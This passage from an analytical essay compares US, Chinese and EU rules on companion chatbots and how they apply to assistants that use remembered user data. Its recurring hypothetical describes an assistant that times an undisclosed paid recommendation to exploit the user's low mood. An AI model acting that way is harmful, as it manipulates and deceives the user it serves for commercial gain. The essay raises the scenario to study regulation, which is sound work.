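California's SB 243, which has applied since the start of 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the law covers an AI system that adapts its replies to the user, sounds human and can satisfy social needs. Human-like features and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" are part of that test. The definition does not mention retaining information about the user, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot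 Legislation* points out, but memory would help to show that a chatbot can sustain a relationship.

A general assistant is more likely to fall under California's definition than New York's. California excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service and productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for company or comfort. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warn that the broad definition could make ordinary assistants subject to the law.

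Even if both laws covered Joan's assistant, they would do little about its use of her memories. New York requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours. It also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. California requires a similar procedure, and a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours.

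These duties address emergencies and deception about what the user is talking to. Joan could read that her assistant isn't human and still not know that it had waited until a Sunday night to give its advice about the course. New York's law uses memory to identify a companion chatbot but doesn't limit using that memory to persuade.

### California's default against memory for children

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with stricter ones. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the default settings for child users: no persistent conversational memory, no push notifications, at most one hour of continuous use and at most two hours a day. Only a parent or guardian with a linked account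 can change these settings.

Turning off both memory and notifications makes sense because, to reach a user at a weak moment, an assistant has to predict when that moment is likely to come and may have to contact the user first. With both features off, it could still respond to a child who opened the app in distress, but it couldn't use last month's chats to predict the distress or send a message to exploit it.

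Special provisions on memory apply from age 16, so having memory off by default might not have protected Adam, who was 16, in the same way as a younger child. Adults get this protection only if an operator applies the child settings to everyone instead of checking ages. The operator could then turn on memory for Joan only once it knew she was an adult.

The law also requires risk assessments, a crisis procedure and independent safety audits. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). An audit could be useful if the auditor examined how an assistant uses stored facts, but the emphasis is on child safety rather than commercial influence.

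Newsom signed a separate four-year ban on the sale and manufacture of toys with chatbots for children under 16. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* counts more than two dozen state laws on children's safety with social media and AI in 2026. In New York, a bill to ban companion features considered unsafe for minors reached its third reading in the State Senate. Congress does not appear to have passed a law specifically on companion chatbots.

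### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm, especially to children, and how they use personal information from conversations. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry.

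The answers could still be valuable evidence, because a company's internal records could show whether Joan's assistant chose Sunday night or she happened to open the app then.

The FTC can also act against any company, whether or not it sells companion chatbots, under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC could have a case if Joan's assistant presented the course as neutral advice while its operator earned a secret commission. If the assistant disclosed the commission but hid its reason for choosing Sunday night, the FTC would have to argue that the timing mattered too.

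A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Joan can hardly avoid a tactic she doesn't know about. She might lose only the price of a course, but the FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. Such a harm would not be enough under Article 5. For a first violation, however, the FTC usually obtains an order to change the practice, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

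### Would these rules stop a well-timed sales pitch?

Suppose Joan's assistant has learned that she gives in more easily when she feels low. It waits until she seems to be in that mood, then recommends the course without mentioning the commission. The rules would treat this very differently:

| Rule or remedy | Does it cover her assistant? | Does it address the timing? |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on psychological manipulation | Only if it provides continuing emotional interaction | Yes, if the timing leads her into an unreasonable decision that harms her interests |
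| New York's companion law | Probably not | No |
| California's SB 243 | Quite possibly | No |
| California's Adam's Law | Possibly, but the defaults protect her only if the operator applies them to adults | Indirectly, by turning off memory and notifications |
| FTC action | Yes | Possibly, as part of an unfair or deceptive practice |
| A private lawsuit | Yes, if she has a legal claim | Only if she can prove that it harmed her |

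A ban on the technique suits this case best, because timing a reply to exploit a user's mood would be just as manipulative in an office assistant as in a companion chatbot. China's ban applies only to emotional services, so it wouldn't cover the office assistant, whereas Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems of every kind. Any such ban is hard to enforce, because someone has to show that the system exploited the mood and didn't just happen to reply during it.

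Duties that apply to a kind of product are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a notice appears every three hours or whether memory is off in a child's account. But those checks would miss the tactic in an adult's account, and a company can redesign or relabel its product so that it falls outside the definition.

Suing after harm avoids the problem of definition, and a lawsuit can reveal internal records. But suing works poorly for small losses that nobody notices. Joan is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one course, and she may never suspect that her mood had anything to do with the offer. A government agency or a state attorney general could act for many such users at once, as in the state suits against OpenAI.

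### Free speech and vague definitions

PocketGamer.biz's *California enacts new social media curbs for children under 16*, citing Reuters, reports that critics of California's package raised concerns about free speech and privacy. An assistant's advice consists of words, so a law that forbids certain emotional appeals could restrict speech because of its content. A limit on using memories to sell things might also be open to challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing without the doctors' consent.

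But Vermont's law let many others use the same records, and the Court indicated that a broader privacy law would be a different case. A default that turns memory off for every purpose is therefore probably easier to defend than a rule that restricts memory only for sales. American courts also give misleading commercial speech no constitutional protection, and they tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot isn't human. In the suit against Character.AI, a judge had already rejected the company's early argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but higher courts could disagree.

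The objection is stronger against time limits and age checks. Time limits restrict how long a child can talk to a chatbot, and age checks may require adults to give up personal information before they can use one freely. Supporters can answer that parents may change the limits, and that an operator can skip the age check by giving everyone the child settings. Skipping the check protects privacy, but the child settings take memory away from adults who find it useful.

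Vague rules are a problem in both countries. China's rules leave open when indulging a user becomes excessive or when a decision becomes unreasonable. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese legal study of the rules, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that key concepts need better definitions. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and clearer duties for companies that supply a service only indirectly. They would also consider a person's mental state when deciding who needs special protection, which could help a grieving or depressed adult whom age-based rules overlook.

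More precise definitions would give companies fairer warning but can make a law easier to avoid. New York's definition is fairly specific, and an assistant that lacks one of the listed features isn't covered. California's is harder to avoid, but it leaves the makers of ordinary assistants unsure whether they have to comply. Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by regulating conduct directly, for example by banning paid recommendations timed to a user's remembered mood. Joan's assistant would then be covered even if its maker sold it only for office work.
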